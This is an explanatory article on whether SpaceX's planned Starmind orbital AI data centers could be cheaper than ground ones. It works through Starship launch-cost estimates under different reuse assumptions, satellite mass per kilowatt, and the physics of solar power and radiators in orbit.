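# Launch costs and the economic case for SpaceX's Starmind orbital data centers

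## What is Starmind, and why is its case said to depend on launch costs?

Starmind is a plan by SpaceX, Elon Musk's American rocket and satellite company, to do AI computing in orbit. Each satellite would carry AI chips, power them with its own solar panels and send the results to users on Earth. Engineers call such satellites orbital data centers. SpaceX wants to launch up to a million of them. If each supplied its chips with an average of 120 kilowatts, not counting power for cooling and other equipment, a million satellites would provide 120 gigawatts of computing power. SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II complexes in and around Memphis, which the company believes are the largest AI training clusters on Earth, together provide about one gigawatt, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files a Form S-1, which includes the prospectus for investors,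 before it first sells shares to the public in the United States.

No Starmind satellite has flown yet, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates satellite communications in the US, granted the plan a licence with conditions on 25 November 2026. The licence covers satellites 70 to 75 metres across, at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, as Szondy (2026) reported in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The dispute over whether computing in orbit would be cheaper than computing on the ground is mostly about what it costs to lift a kilogram into orbit.

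### Power, heat and data in orbit

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre facing the Sun. On the ground, night, cloud, haze and the low angle of the morning and evening Sun remove most of that. SpaceX says solar panels in orbit get more than five times as much energy per unit of area. That is about right, because 1,360 watts around the clock comes to about 33 kilowatt-hours per square metre a day, compared with around six in a sunny desert.

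An ordinary satellite in low Earth orbit would miss much of this sunlight, because it circles the planet about every 90 minutes and spends about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. SpaceX therefore plans to use a Sun-synchronous orbit, which passes close to the poles. The orbit is tilted so that the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the orbital plane by just under one degree a day. The Earth moves around the Sun at the same rate, so the plane keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, so its panels are lit nearly all the time.

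Starmind's solar power would be nearly continuous. SpaceX's *Starmind* page describes it as continuous, but at 600 kilometres, the planned altitude of the first design, each orbit passes through the Earth's shadow for up to about twenty minutes during roughly three months around one solstice. The satellite then has to draw on a battery or slow its chips, but it needs no fuel or grid connection. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), which assesses whether the idea is technically and economically feasible, presents the cost of energy as the main reason for going to orbit.

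Removing heat is harder. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which air and water carry away on the ground. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light, which takes large panels. In Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, compared the servers to "little volcanoes" and said it is very hard to get the heat off them.

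A surface of area *A* at absolute temperature *T* radiates a power of *εσAT*⁴, where *ε* is its emissivity (close to 0.9 for a good radiator) and *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 60 °C that gives about 630 watts per square metre. To shed 120 kilowatts, a satellite would need about 190 square metres of radiating surface, or a panel half that size with both faces open to space. It would need somewhat more to offset the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, a hotter radiator can be much smaller. At 80 °C the satellite would need about 150 square metres, but its chips would have to run with warmer coolant.

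SpaceX lists cooling among the advantages of orbit. A ground data center runs chillers, cooling towers and fans, and the company expects its satellites to use about a tenth as much power for cooling. This is consistent with Ekblaw's complaint, because cooling in orbit uses little electricity but a lot of hardware, which has to be launched. Scientific American also noted that radiators add significant mass to the launch.

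The satellites would send results by laser to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing constellation of about 9,600 internet satellites, which would pass the data to the ground. Distance adds little delay, since light covers 600 kilometres in two thousandths of a second. The amount of computing hardware that fits on one satellite is more of a limit. TechSpot reported that Musk compared the first design to a single Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet of AI servers rated at 140 kilowatts. Training a large AI model takes a great many such racks, linked by very fast connections. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, splits more easily into separate jobs, and it is the example SpaceX gives of work for the satellites.

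### The plan and its timetable

SpaceX applied to the FCC in January 2026 (Basenor, *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, 2026) for permission to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes from about 500 to 2,000 kilometres (Techstrong.it). In February it took over xAI, Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, which brought it the Memphis data centers and a large demand for computing. By early April Musk had shown a first design, the "AI Sat Mini", with solar arrays about 180 metres across (Michigan Public, 2026).

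A smaller satellite, AI1, followed on 8 June. Musk presented it in a 30-minute video days before the company's stock market debut, and Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) described the project as driving the share sale. The constellation was named Starmind the same month. US regulators declared the share registration effective on 11 June, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Filing of Final Prospectus* (2026). The design, the name and the sales pitch to investors all appeared within a few weeks of one another, which is relevant when reading any of them.

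AI1 is 20 metres tall and 70 metres wide with its panels out. SpaceX gives its computing power as 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, and its "vehicle efficiency" as 70 kilowatts per ton. The company does not say which power figure the efficiency refers to, but it implies a mass of 1.7 metric tons using the average or 2.1 using the peak. At the rated efficiency, the satellite's mass is about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, including the chips.

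In August SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia announced that they would jointly develop the AI1 satellite, which will carry Nvidia's Vera processors and Rubin AI chips. But SpaceX says the satellite is open to chips from any supplier, and it plans to make its own chips in a joint factory project with Tesla called Terafab.

Prototypes are due in early 2027. SpaceX is building the Gigasat Factory in Bastrop, Texas, and hopes to produce and deploy thousands of satellites from there "starting as soon as late 2027". In the prospectus, SpaceX expected to begin deployment slightly later, "as early as 2028".

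### What SpaceX and Musk claim

SpaceX bases its argument on the cost per token, the small unit of text or image that an AI model reads and writes. In its prospectus, the company divides this cost into the model, the computing hardware and the energy. It expects an advantage in hardware because it will design its own chips, and in energy because a solar array costs almost nothing to run once it is in space.

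The other half of the case is speed. The industry uses "time to power" for the wait between deciding to build a data center and having electricity for it. SpaceX cites a benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on a new site. The company reasons that if satellites could skip that wait, it could switch on the newest chips before its competitors and earn more from them while they are new. It also argues that nobody else has everything the project needs: the rockets, a satellite factory, a laser network already in orbit and experience running large data centers. Notebookcheck also mentions the hope of avoiding local opposition, zoning permits and limits on water.

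Musk has made much bolder claims about timing than SpaceX makes in its prospectus. Forethought quotes him as saying "The lowest-cost place to put AI will be space", and that this will be true "within two years, maybe three", which means by 2028 or 2029. Given the prospectus's schedule for the first working satellites, orbital data centers would have to become cheaper than terrestrial ones at about the same time as those satellites arrive. SpaceX gives no date for this crossover in the prospectus, and writes only that orbital data centers "can eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time".

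In an early draft of the same document, SpaceX warned that its plans for orbital computing were at an early stage, relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". Reuters reported on the draft in April, in a story The Star published as *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The amended filing of 1 June repeats the quoted phrase and applies it to a longer list of ventures, from chip factories to a lunar economy. It also describes the technology as not yet proven "at commercial scale, or at all".

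US securities law requires companies to list what could go wrong, and the list protects them if it does. A general warning that a new venture may fail is therefore close to boilerplate and is weak evidence of what SpaceX privately expects. Other passages are more specific and informative. The most important on cost is SpaceX's sentence about Starship, its new rocket: "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling."

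Starship is a very large rocket that SpaceX has been testing since 2023 and that has now made its first orbital flights. Full reuse means recovering and reflying both of its stages, the booster and the ship. Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, reuses only the booster. SpaceX says that without full reuse, Starship could still launch some early AI satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost.

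### The argument of July 2026

In July 2026, critics argued that Starmind will pay off only if costs fall drastically, above all the cost of flying Starship. "How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?", a 15 July article by Eric Berger, who covers space for Ars Technica, is the main text.

Few dispute the critics' claim that orbital data centers will make economic sense only if launch costs fall. SpaceX accepts it in the sentence on reusability. Philip Johnston, chief executive of Starcloud, a startup that also plans orbital data centers, has told investors who doubt that Starship will work not to put money into his company, Michigan Public reported. Google, which has also studied the idea, believes launch costs must fall from around $1,000 per kilogram at present to $200 before data centers in space begin to make sense.

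AI1 weighs about 14 kilograms per kilowatt of computing power, so launching it at $1,000 per kilogram adds about $14,000 to the price of each kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launch adds less than $3,000. A million AI1 satellites would weigh between 1.7 and 2.1 million tons, so launching them would cost $1.7 trillion or more at $1,000 per kilogram, and roughly $340 billion to $430 billion at $200. These totals exclude the cost of the satellites and their chips.

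SpaceX's target for Starship is close to Google's threshold. The company aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average that it puts at $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 per kilogram or less. Launch price, which an outside customer pays, can be far higher than launch cost, which is what a flight costs the company that flies it. Cost is the relevant figure for Starmind because SpaceX would be launching its own satellites.

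Cheap launch may still fall short. Take one kilowatt of computing power over a fixed number of years, and suppose for simplicity that the chips cost the same and last equally long in both places. Orbit saves the cost of the ground building, with its power and cooling equipment, and the electricity bill; call the total *G*. In exchange SpaceX has to pay for the rest of the satellite, *S*, and for lifting the whole thing, which costs the mass per kilowatt, *m*, times the launch cost per kilogram, *L*. Orbit and ground match when *S* + *mL* = *G*, so the break-even launch cost is

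*L* = (*G* − *S*) / *m*

A heavier satellite lowers the break-even launch price. If the satellite without its chips costs more than everything it saves on the ground, the break-even price is negative, and an orbital data center would cost more than one on the ground even if Starship launches were free.

The claim that Starmind will pay therefore rests on five premises, each open to a check against evidence.

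1. Launch becomes cheap enough. This needs full reuse of Starship, quick turnaround between flights, and a cost per kilogram somewhere near the level that Google named.

2. The satellites are light and cheap. AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton is the specification of a machine that has yet to fly. For its long-term goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX assumes more than 100 kilowatts per metric ton, a further improvement of over 40%. On price, the company offers mainly the assurance that AI1 is simpler than the Starlink satellites it already builds in large numbers.

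3. They last long enough to earn back their cost. On the ground a technician can swap a failed or outdated server, while in orbit each replacement takes a launch or a robot, as The Next Web pointed out. SpaceX concedes that its satellites have shorter useful lives than the computers they carry, so that good chips may be lost along with an ageing spacecraft. With lives of about five years, a full constellation would retire some 200,000 satellites every year, by the estimate in *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste*. Replacing them would mean lifting at least 340,000 tons a year just to stand still.

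4. SpaceX can fly often enough. The goal of 100 gigawatts a year implies about a million tons to orbit annually. In its whole history up to the end of March 2026 the company had launched about 7,400. Starship's current version has a design payload of 100 tons with full reuse, so a million tons means 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. A planned later version with double the payload would halve that.

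5. Power on the ground is really short. The saving *G* is large only if electricity and sites on Earth stay scarce or expensive. SpaceX points to US electricity generation, which barely grew between 2008 and 2023 and has grown by less than 3% a year since. It also admits that a breakthrough in nuclear energy, or slower growth in demand for AI, could remove much of the reason to leave the ground. Its own record is awkward here. SpaceX boasts in the same prospectus that it brought the first cluster of Colossus online in 122 days and the first of Colossus II in 91, with heavy use of natural gas turbines. A company that can find power on Earth in three or four months has less to gain from orbit than one that waits two years for it.

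## What does a Starship launch cost, and how far could the cost fall?

Every public figure for the cost of a Starship flight is an estimate or a target. The rocket has reached orbit only twice, and by mid-November 2026 SpaceX had not flown any ship a second time. Estimates therefore start from Falcon 9's record over hundreds of flights and from guesses about how much of that record will carry over to Starship.

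### What Falcon 9 costs and what customers pay

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 flight at about $74 million. *spacex files for the largest ipo*, an investment newsletter by longyield, estimates that a flight with a well-used booster costs the company less than $28 million. If that is right, SpaceX keeps more than 60% of the list price. Refurbishing the booster accounts for only about $250,000 of the cost. A new booster costs tens of millions to build, and one has flown 34 times. Most of the remaining cost presumably goes to the upper stage, which SpaceX builds new for every flight, and to crews, recovery ships and launch pads.

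Converting these sums into dollars per kilogram requires a payload figure, and much of the confusion in published numbers comes from which figure is used. SpaceX gives Falcon 9's maximum payload as 22,800 kilograms, which assumes that the booster burns all its fuel on the way up and falls into the sea. If the booster keeps enough fuel to land, the rocket lifts about 17,500 kilograms. New Space Economy traces the familiar figure of $2,720 per kilogram to a 2018 NASA paper, which divided the list price at the time, $62 million, by 22,800 kilograms. But that price was for a flight on which SpaceX could recover the booster, so the result is too low for both kinds of flight.

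Other sources measure launch cost per kilogram differently. Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a design study for AI satellites, uses prices of $3,600 for Falcon 9 with booster recovery and $1,800 for Falcon Heavy, a larger rocket with three Falcon 9 boosters side by side. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* puts the price commercial customers pay for Falcon 9 at $2,700 to $3,000. According to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*, the prospectus relies on NASA figures of $2,700 for Falcon 9 and, for Falcon Heavy, a 92% cut from the historical average of $18,500, to about $1,500. Forethought also takes about $1,500 as the present-day launch cost.

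The figures for named rockets are all prices. The newsletter estimates that a Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX itself $28 million for 17,500 kilograms, or about $1,600 per kilogram. The current list price works out to about $4,200 per kilogram for the same payload. With Starmind, SpaceX would be launching its own satellites, as it did on the 123 of its 165 Falcon flights in 2025 that carried Starlink, so the right baseline is its cost of $1,600. A Starship that flew for $200 per kilogram would cut that cost by a factor of eight. Starting from Google's $3,600 gives a factor of eighteen, but that compares a price with a cost.

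### The arithmetic of reuse

To estimate what a Starship flight costs, start with the booster and divide what it costs to build by the number of times it flies. Do the same for the ship. Then add what SpaceX spends on each flight for propellant, ground crews and refurbishment, and divide the total by the payload:

*L* = (*B*/*b* + *U*/*u* + *O*) / *P*

Here *L* is the launch cost per kilogram, *B* and *U* are the costs of building the booster and the ship (the upper stage), *b* and *u* are the numbers of flights each makes, *O* is the operating cost per flight, and *P* is the payload in kilograms.

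In May 2026, Forethought estimated how much reuse would lower the cost of a Starship launch. It assumed that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build, with $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the ship, and that operations initially cost $5 million a flight. If SpaceX throws both stages away, a flight costs $95 million and lifts 200 tons, which is $475 per kilogram. If each booster flies ten times, the booster's cost per flight falls to $6 million and the whole flight costs $41 million. The payload drops to 180 tons because the booster has to carry fuel for landing, so the cost per kilogram is $228. If each ship also flies ten times, the flight costs $14 million. The ship then needs landing fuel too, which reduces the payload to 150 tons, and the cost per kilogram is $93.

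| Forethought's case | Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Hardware per flight | Operations per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable | 1 | 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 tons | $475 |
| Booster reuse | 10 | 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 tons | $228 |
| Full reuse, early | 10 | 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 tons | $93 |
| Full reuse, like Falcon | 25 | 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 tons | $51 |
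| Full reuse, better than Falcon | 50 | 50 | $1.8 million | $3 million | 150 tons | $32 |
| Full reuse, bullish | 100 | 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 tons | $19 |

Most of the saving from reuse comes from the first few flights. If boosters last ten flights and Forethought's other assumptions hold, flying each ship twice brings the cost to $173 per kilogram, below SpaceX's target of $185. With a payload of 100 tons instead of 150, each ship would have to fly four times to beat that target. On these numbers, reaching the roughly $200 per kilogram that SpaceX and Google have in mind would require fairly modest reuse, while reaching $50 would require very extensive reuse.

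How long a stage lasts depends on accidents as well as wear. If SpaceX loses a stage on one flight in ten, the average stage makes ten flights, however durable it is. An average of 25 flights requires losing a stage on no more than 4% of flights. Forethought calls its 25-flight case "like Falcon", but it says a typical Falcon booster is reused around 15 times and the record is 33. Falcon's record also covers only boosters, which face much milder conditions on their return than Starship's upper stage does.

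The lower rows of the table also assume that operating costs fall from $5 million a flight to $2 million. If they stayed at $5 million, a hundred flights per stage would bring the cost to $39 per kilogram instead of $19. Forethought puts the practical floor at about $13 per kilogram, based on $0.9 million for propellant and perhaps $1.1 million for ground operations, spread over 150 tons. Those two costs use up the whole $2 million operations budget in the hundred-flight case, leaving nothing for refurbishment.

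The Next Web reports an even lower target of $10 to $100 per kilogram, which it says assumes a $90 million Starship flying 100 times. The bottom of that range is below Forethought's estimated minimum. SpaceX could reach $10 per kilogram only with a bigger payload, such as the 200 tons it plans for a later version, and almost no refurbishment.

### Smaller payloads and dearer refurbishment

Tim Farrar, a satellite market analyst whose note to clients is quoted in *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026), is much more pessimistic about a Starship without full reuse. He thinks a launch might cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram, which is more than twice Forethought's per-kilogram figure for a fully expendable Starship. The gap comes mostly from payload, since their estimates of the cost per flight are close ($100 million and $95 million). Forethought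 assumes an expendable Starship can carry 200 tons, while Farrar assumes 100 and adds that even this "is by no means a foregone conclusion".

The same thing happens to the cheaper cases. At the current version's design payload of 100 tons, Forethought's $93 becomes $140.

Refurbishment could matter even more. After propellant and ground operations, Forethought's ten-flight case leaves about $3 million a flight for refurbishing both stages, or 3% of what they cost to build. The table below uses a hypothetical figure five times as high, $15 million a flight, regardless of how many flights each stage makes.

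| Flights per stage | 150 tons, Forethought's operations | 100 tons, Forethought's operations | 150 tons, $15 million refurbishment | 100 tons, $15 million refurbishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $93 | $140 | $173 | $260 |
| 25 | $51 | $76 | $137 | $206 |
| 50 | $32 | $48 | $125 | $188 |
| 100 | $19 | $29 | $119 | $179 |

With refurbishment this expensive, even going from ten flights per stage to a hundred cuts the cost by less than a third, because each stage still needs costly repairs after every flight. NASA had the same problem with the Space Shuttle. It reused its orbiters for thirty years, but inspecting and repairing them between flights took so much labour that launches stayed expensive.

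Google's paper includes a similar test for a future Starship with a 200-ton payload. If refurbishment costs about 1% of the vehicle's cost, a figure that comes from Falcon 9, and every component flies a hundred times, the paper puts the launch cost at $15 per kilogram or less. With refurbishment at 15%, its estimate rises to $38, which looks too low. Google's figure of $460 per kilogram without reuse implies a rocket that costs about $90 million. Refurbishment at 15% of that would cost $13.5 million a flight, or $68 per kilogram, before any other costs. The paper seems to apply the percentage to only part of the rocket. Applying it to the whole rocket would bring the launch cost to about $80 per kilogram.

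The formula also leaves out development costs. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship, including $3 billion in 2025, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. Spread over 1,000 flights of 150 tons each, $15 billion adds $100 per kilogram, or $10 if spread over 10,000 such flights. SpaceX has already spent this money, so it should not affect whether the next launch is worth making, but investors who want it back have to count it. If SpaceX keeps spending $3 billion a year, that ongoing expense would add $30 million to each flight at 100 flights a year, which is more than twice the entire cost of a flight in Forethought's ten-flight case.

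### Where Starship stands in December 2026

By early 2026 SpaceX had flown Starship 11 times without going into orbit. It could catch a returning booster with the arms of its launch tower. The upper stage, called the ship, had been less reliable, with three failures in a row in early 2025 followed by two controlled splashdowns. Version 3, the current model, first flew on Flight 12. On Flight 13, a suborbital test on 24 July, the ship released operational Starlink V3 satellites for the first time (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*). Some of the booster's engines failed to relight for its splashdown.

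Starship's Flight 14 reached orbit on 28 September, although an engine failed on each stage during the climb. According to the company's account, reprinted in David's *SpaceX Report* (2026), the ship burned its five remaining engines for longer than planned, then relit one to enter orbit. It released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, all of which made contact. Because of the lost engine, controllers cut the flight short and brought the ship down in the Pacific. SpaceX planned to put Starship into routine use before the end of the year, according to KSL's *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time, deploys Starlink satellites* (2026).

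On Flight 15, on 13 November, SpaceX tried to catch both stages at the launch tower. The ship released another 26 satellites, spent about 22 and a half hours in space and returned to Texas, where the tower caught it, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). The booster had a low-fuel alarm, and its engines stopped too soon on the way back. It diverted into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded. It would have been the first Version 3 booster to be caught, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX sends Starship into orbit but diverts its booster* (2026), so the three boosters SpaceX has caught were all older designs.

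No ship had flown twice by then. The catch on 14 November was the first recovery of a Starship from orbit (CBS News, *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket after fiery plunge*, 2026), so that ship is the first real candidate for a second flight. SpaceX has reflown a Super Heavy booster twice, but it has yet to show rapid reflight of either stage (Wall, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, 2026). In the formula, *b* and *u* are both still 1 for the current version of Starship.

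Starship's payloads have also been well below the design figure. SpaceX reported that Flight 14 carried 26 satellites but didn't give their mass. If a Starlink V3 weighs about two tons, the usual estimate, the payload was a little over 50 tons, roughly half of what Starship Version 3 should eventually carry. At Forethought's figure of $95 million for a rocket that flies once, that works out to about $1,800 per kilogram, slightly more than Falcon 9 costs SpaceX today. This is weak evidence of Starship's eventual cost, since test flights don't need to be full, but Starship does not yet have a cost advantage over Falcon 9.

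The heat shield is the main reason to doubt that the ship will soon be cheap to refly. Reentry from orbit heats the ship's underside to more than 1,400 °C, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship. A Falcon 9 booster doesn't get this hot because it separates at less than a third of orbital speed, with roughly a tenth as much energy per kilogram to shed. After Flight 13, Dan Rasky, who spent nearly four decades working on heat-shield materials at NASA, called Starship's current system "a dead-end for all missions that require full and rapid reusability". He had studied images of the ship with two other spaceflight veterans, according to *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13* (Lapointe, 2026).

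That was in July, before SpaceX had a ship back from orbit to inspect. It now has one, and should learn a good deal from the tiles about how much work the ship will need between flights. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, points out that the catch did not prove the ship can fly again, and that SpaceX must first assess the heat shield, the engines and other systems. If most of the tiles can stay on, Forethought's figure of $3 million for refurbishment looks possible. If crews have to strip and replace large areas by hand, the right-hand columns of the second table are closer to the truth.

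Slow turnaround would also raise the cost, even if each repair were cheap. Suppose a launch site and its staff cost $200 million a year regardless of how often they launch. That adds $2 million to each flight at 100 flights a year, and $20 million at ten. SpaceX's record for reflying a Falcon booster is nine days. For Starship it is aiming at three flights a day, and Musk has spoken of 10,000 launches a year by 2030. Reaching Forethought's $5 million for operations would require Starship to fly regularly, but far less often than that.

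### Google's projection of $200 per kilogram

A launch price of $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s is plausible, according to Google's paper. The projection uses a learning curve, an empirical rule under which the price of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount produced doubles. Solar panels have followed one for over forty years, getting about 20% cheaper with every doubling. Google found a similar rate for SpaceX, counting the total mass the company has launched and the lowest price it has charged per kilogram. With a 20% rate, the price *p* after *d* doublings is

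*p* = *p*₀ × 0.8ᵈ, where *d* = log₂(*M*/*M*₀)

The curve starts at the introduction of Falcon Heavy, when the price *p*₀ was about $1,800 and SpaceX had launched a total *M*₀ of about 400 tons. For the price to fall ninefold to $200, the total *M* would have to double 9.8 times, to about 370,000 tons. That would take around 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each, or 180 a year for ten years, and twice as many flights at 100 tons each. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tons by then, the curve would give $300.

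The tonnage required depends heavily on the learning rate, which Google says could be from 18% to 24% with reasonable choices of data. At 24%, SpaceX would reach $200 after launching about 100,000 tons, and at 18% it would need about 860,000. Google acknowledges how much depends on the starting conditions, and describes the exercise as an assessment of what the economics could support, not a forecast. It also thinks SpaceX is unlikely to launch this much without demand from big new constellations, such as AI satellites. That makes it somewhat circular to use the estimate for Starmind, because the satellites that need lower launch costs would also have to supply much of the launch traffic that brings them down.

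Launch prices have not followed the curve since Falcon Heavy's debut in 2018. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons by the end of March 2026, a little over four doublings from 400 tons, so the curve predicts a price of about $700 per kilogram today. The lowest price quoted for Falcon Heavy is still around $1,500 per kilogram, and Falcon 9 customers pay $2,700 or more. Falcon 9's list price rose from $62 million in 2018 to about $74 million, which is a slight fall after inflation.

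SpaceX became far more experienced over those years, and boosters went from a few flights each to more than thirty. New Space Economy gives several reasons why customers paid more anyway, including inflation, better reliability and SpaceX's stronger market position. Reuse made Falcon 9 much cheaper to fly, and SpaceX kept most of the savings. In Google's own data, too, the big price drops come when SpaceX introduces a new rocket, and prices don't decline smoothly in between. Starship could well bring another such drop, but its size will depend on what SpaceX chooses to charge, which the learning curve cannot predict.

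A cost of $200 per kilogram may still be reasonable. Google's second method, which is closer to Forethought's, estimates SpaceX's cost from the planned specifications of Starship's fourth version. It gives $460 per kilogram without reuse and $60 or less if each component flies ten times. Forethought's ten-flight figure is $93, mostly because it assumes a smaller payload. Its $14 million per launch would come to $70 per kilogram if spread over Google's 200 tons. The two estimates share many inputs, including SpaceX's own specifications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Other work assumes the $200 figure without estimating it independently. For example, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses it as Starship's expected launch cost per kilogram and calculates that launching a gigawatt of orbital computing would cost $2 billion.

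The second method supports $200 per kilogram better than the learning curve does, because it depends on things SpaceX can demonstrate: a ship that flies several times, a payload near the design figure and refurbishment that costs a few million dollars. A cost between $100 and $250 per kilogram around 2030 seems a fair central guess if the recovered ship is easy to refly. A cost of $50 or less would require a reuse record for the upper stage like the one SpaceX took many years to build with Falcon boosters.

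Launch prices may fall later than SpaceX's own costs. Google calculates that SpaceX would charge just under $250 per kilogram if its cost fell to $60 and it kept a 75% margin, the highest estimate of its current margin. Google expects competitors such as Blue Origin to push margins down, but Forethought judges that the closest is three to five years behind SpaceX. Until they catch up, SpaceX could launch its own AI satellites for $60 per kilogram and charge Google about four times as much.

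## How heavy and how expensive is a satellite per kilowatt of computing?

The cost of launching a kilowatt of computing is the launch cost per kilogram times the satellite's mass per kilowatt. SpaceX's rating for AI1 works out to about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that satellites like this have a mass of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, about two to four times as much. He adds up the mass of the satellite's parts, based on the power it has to generate and the heat it has to shed.

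The difference is worth a lot of money. The table shows what it costs to launch one kilowatt of computing power.

| Launch cost per kilogram | 14 kg per kilowatt | 18 kg per kilowatt | 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $21,000 | $27,000 | $60,000 |
| $200 | $2,800 | $3,600 | $8,000 |
| $100 | $1,400 | $1,800 | $4,000 |

Forethought prices the chips and servers at $25,600 per kilowatt. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launching it at $1,500 per kilogram would cost more than twice as much as the computers on board. If it weighs 14 kilograms per kilowatt, launching it at $100 per kilogram would add about 5% to the price of the computers. SpaceX would have to launch the heavier satellite at $70 per kilogram to match the launch cost per kilowatt of the lighter one at $200.

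### What SpaceX's 70 kilowatts per ton means

SpaceX's figure is a design target. In the June video about AI1, transcribed as *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), the company showed what it called a draft of the first version and presented the performance of the solar panels and radiators as assumptions.

SpaceX doesn't specify whether the 70 kilowatts are average or peak power. The 14-kilogram figure is right only if they are average. If they are peak, AI1 weighs 18 kilograms per kilowatt of its 120-kilowatt average power. The middle column of the table covers that case.

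Average power is the better measure because AI1 probably can't sustain its peak. According to Quartz (2026), its solar panels produce 150 kilowatts in total, which is no more than the chips alone draw at full load, and the pumps, lasers and steering also need power. When the chips draw 120 kilowatts, 30 kilowatts are left for everything else, which is the same 25% overhead that Turyshev assumes.

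### Where the kilograms go

Turyshev splits the mass per kilowatt into four parts:

*m* = *m*(solar) + *m*(battery) + *m*(radiator) + *m*(fixed)

Physics and hardware quality determine the first three. The fourth covers everything else on board, including the frame and fuel.

One kilowatt of computing needs 1.25 kilowatts of total power because of the overhead. Losses in the wiring and converters raise the power needed from the solar panels to 1.36 kilowatts, and an allowance for time out of the sunlight raises it to 1.44. Turyshev assumes the panels degrade to 85% of their original output by the end of their lives, so the satellite has to start out with 1.69 kilowatts of panels. At 100 watts per kilogram, those weigh 16.9 kilograms, which is more than SpaceX allows for the entire satellite per kilowatt of computing.

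The figure of 100 watts per kilogram covers the whole deployed array, including its supports, hinges and wiring. Turyshev cites a survey of existing spacecraft in which the figure ranges from 30 to 165. At 200 watts per kilogram, the arrays would have half the mass.

Turyshev's main example includes no battery mass because he assumes an orbit without eclipses. AI1's orbit has some eclipses, the longest lasting about twenty minutes. Keeping the chips running through that one would take about 420 watt-hours per kilowatt of computing. With the best cells in Turyshev's range, and his allowances for ageing and for never draining a battery completely, that requires about 2.5 kilograms of battery per kilowatt, or 300 kilograms for the satellite.

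The satellite could instead pause its chips in the dark and lose only about 4% of a year's computing. Adding 300 kilograms to a two-ton satellite to recover that 4% looks like a poor trade, at least while launch is expensive. If launch were cheap and chips were expensive, the extra mass could be worthwhile.

The fixed part is the hardest to pin down. For a satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing power, Turyshev's ranges are:

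| Part | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Structure and deployment mechanisms | 200–700 |
| Propulsion and propellant | 80–500 |
| Steering and navigation | 30–120 |
| Flight electronics and wiring | 20–80 |
| Communications | 5–80 |
| Housing, cold plates and power supply for the chips | 300–2,000 |
| Radiation shielding | 20–400 |

With a margin of 10% to 25%, this comes to between 700 and 4,000 kilograms, or 7 to 40 kilograms per kilowatt. His headline total uses a slightly lower range of 5 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt. The computers add a great deal to the mass and account for much of the uncertainty, while communications equipment adds very little.

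The chips are light, but the hardware around them is heavy. A rack built for use on the ground, like the Nvidia GB300, weighs about 1.4 tons, or two thirds to four fifths of AI1's total mass. SpaceX therefore can't use a standard rack and has to strip out the steel frame, the trays and most of the casing. Forethought assumes hardware 17% lighter than on the ground in its middle scenario for orbital data centers, and 54% lighter in its optimistic one. Even a 54% cut would leave more than 600 kilograms of rack, or about five kilograms per kilowatt.

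### How large the radiator has to be

Suppose a flat panel of area *A* and temperature *T* radiates from both faces, and each face absorbs *q* watts per square metre from its surroundings. The panel then gets rid of

*P* = 2*A*(*εσT*⁴ − *q*)

SpaceX expects each square metre of AI1's radiators to shed about 1,400 watts of heat. Shedding 150 kilowatts, the full output of the solar panels, would take about 107 square metres. This is close to the 110 square metres given in Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*.

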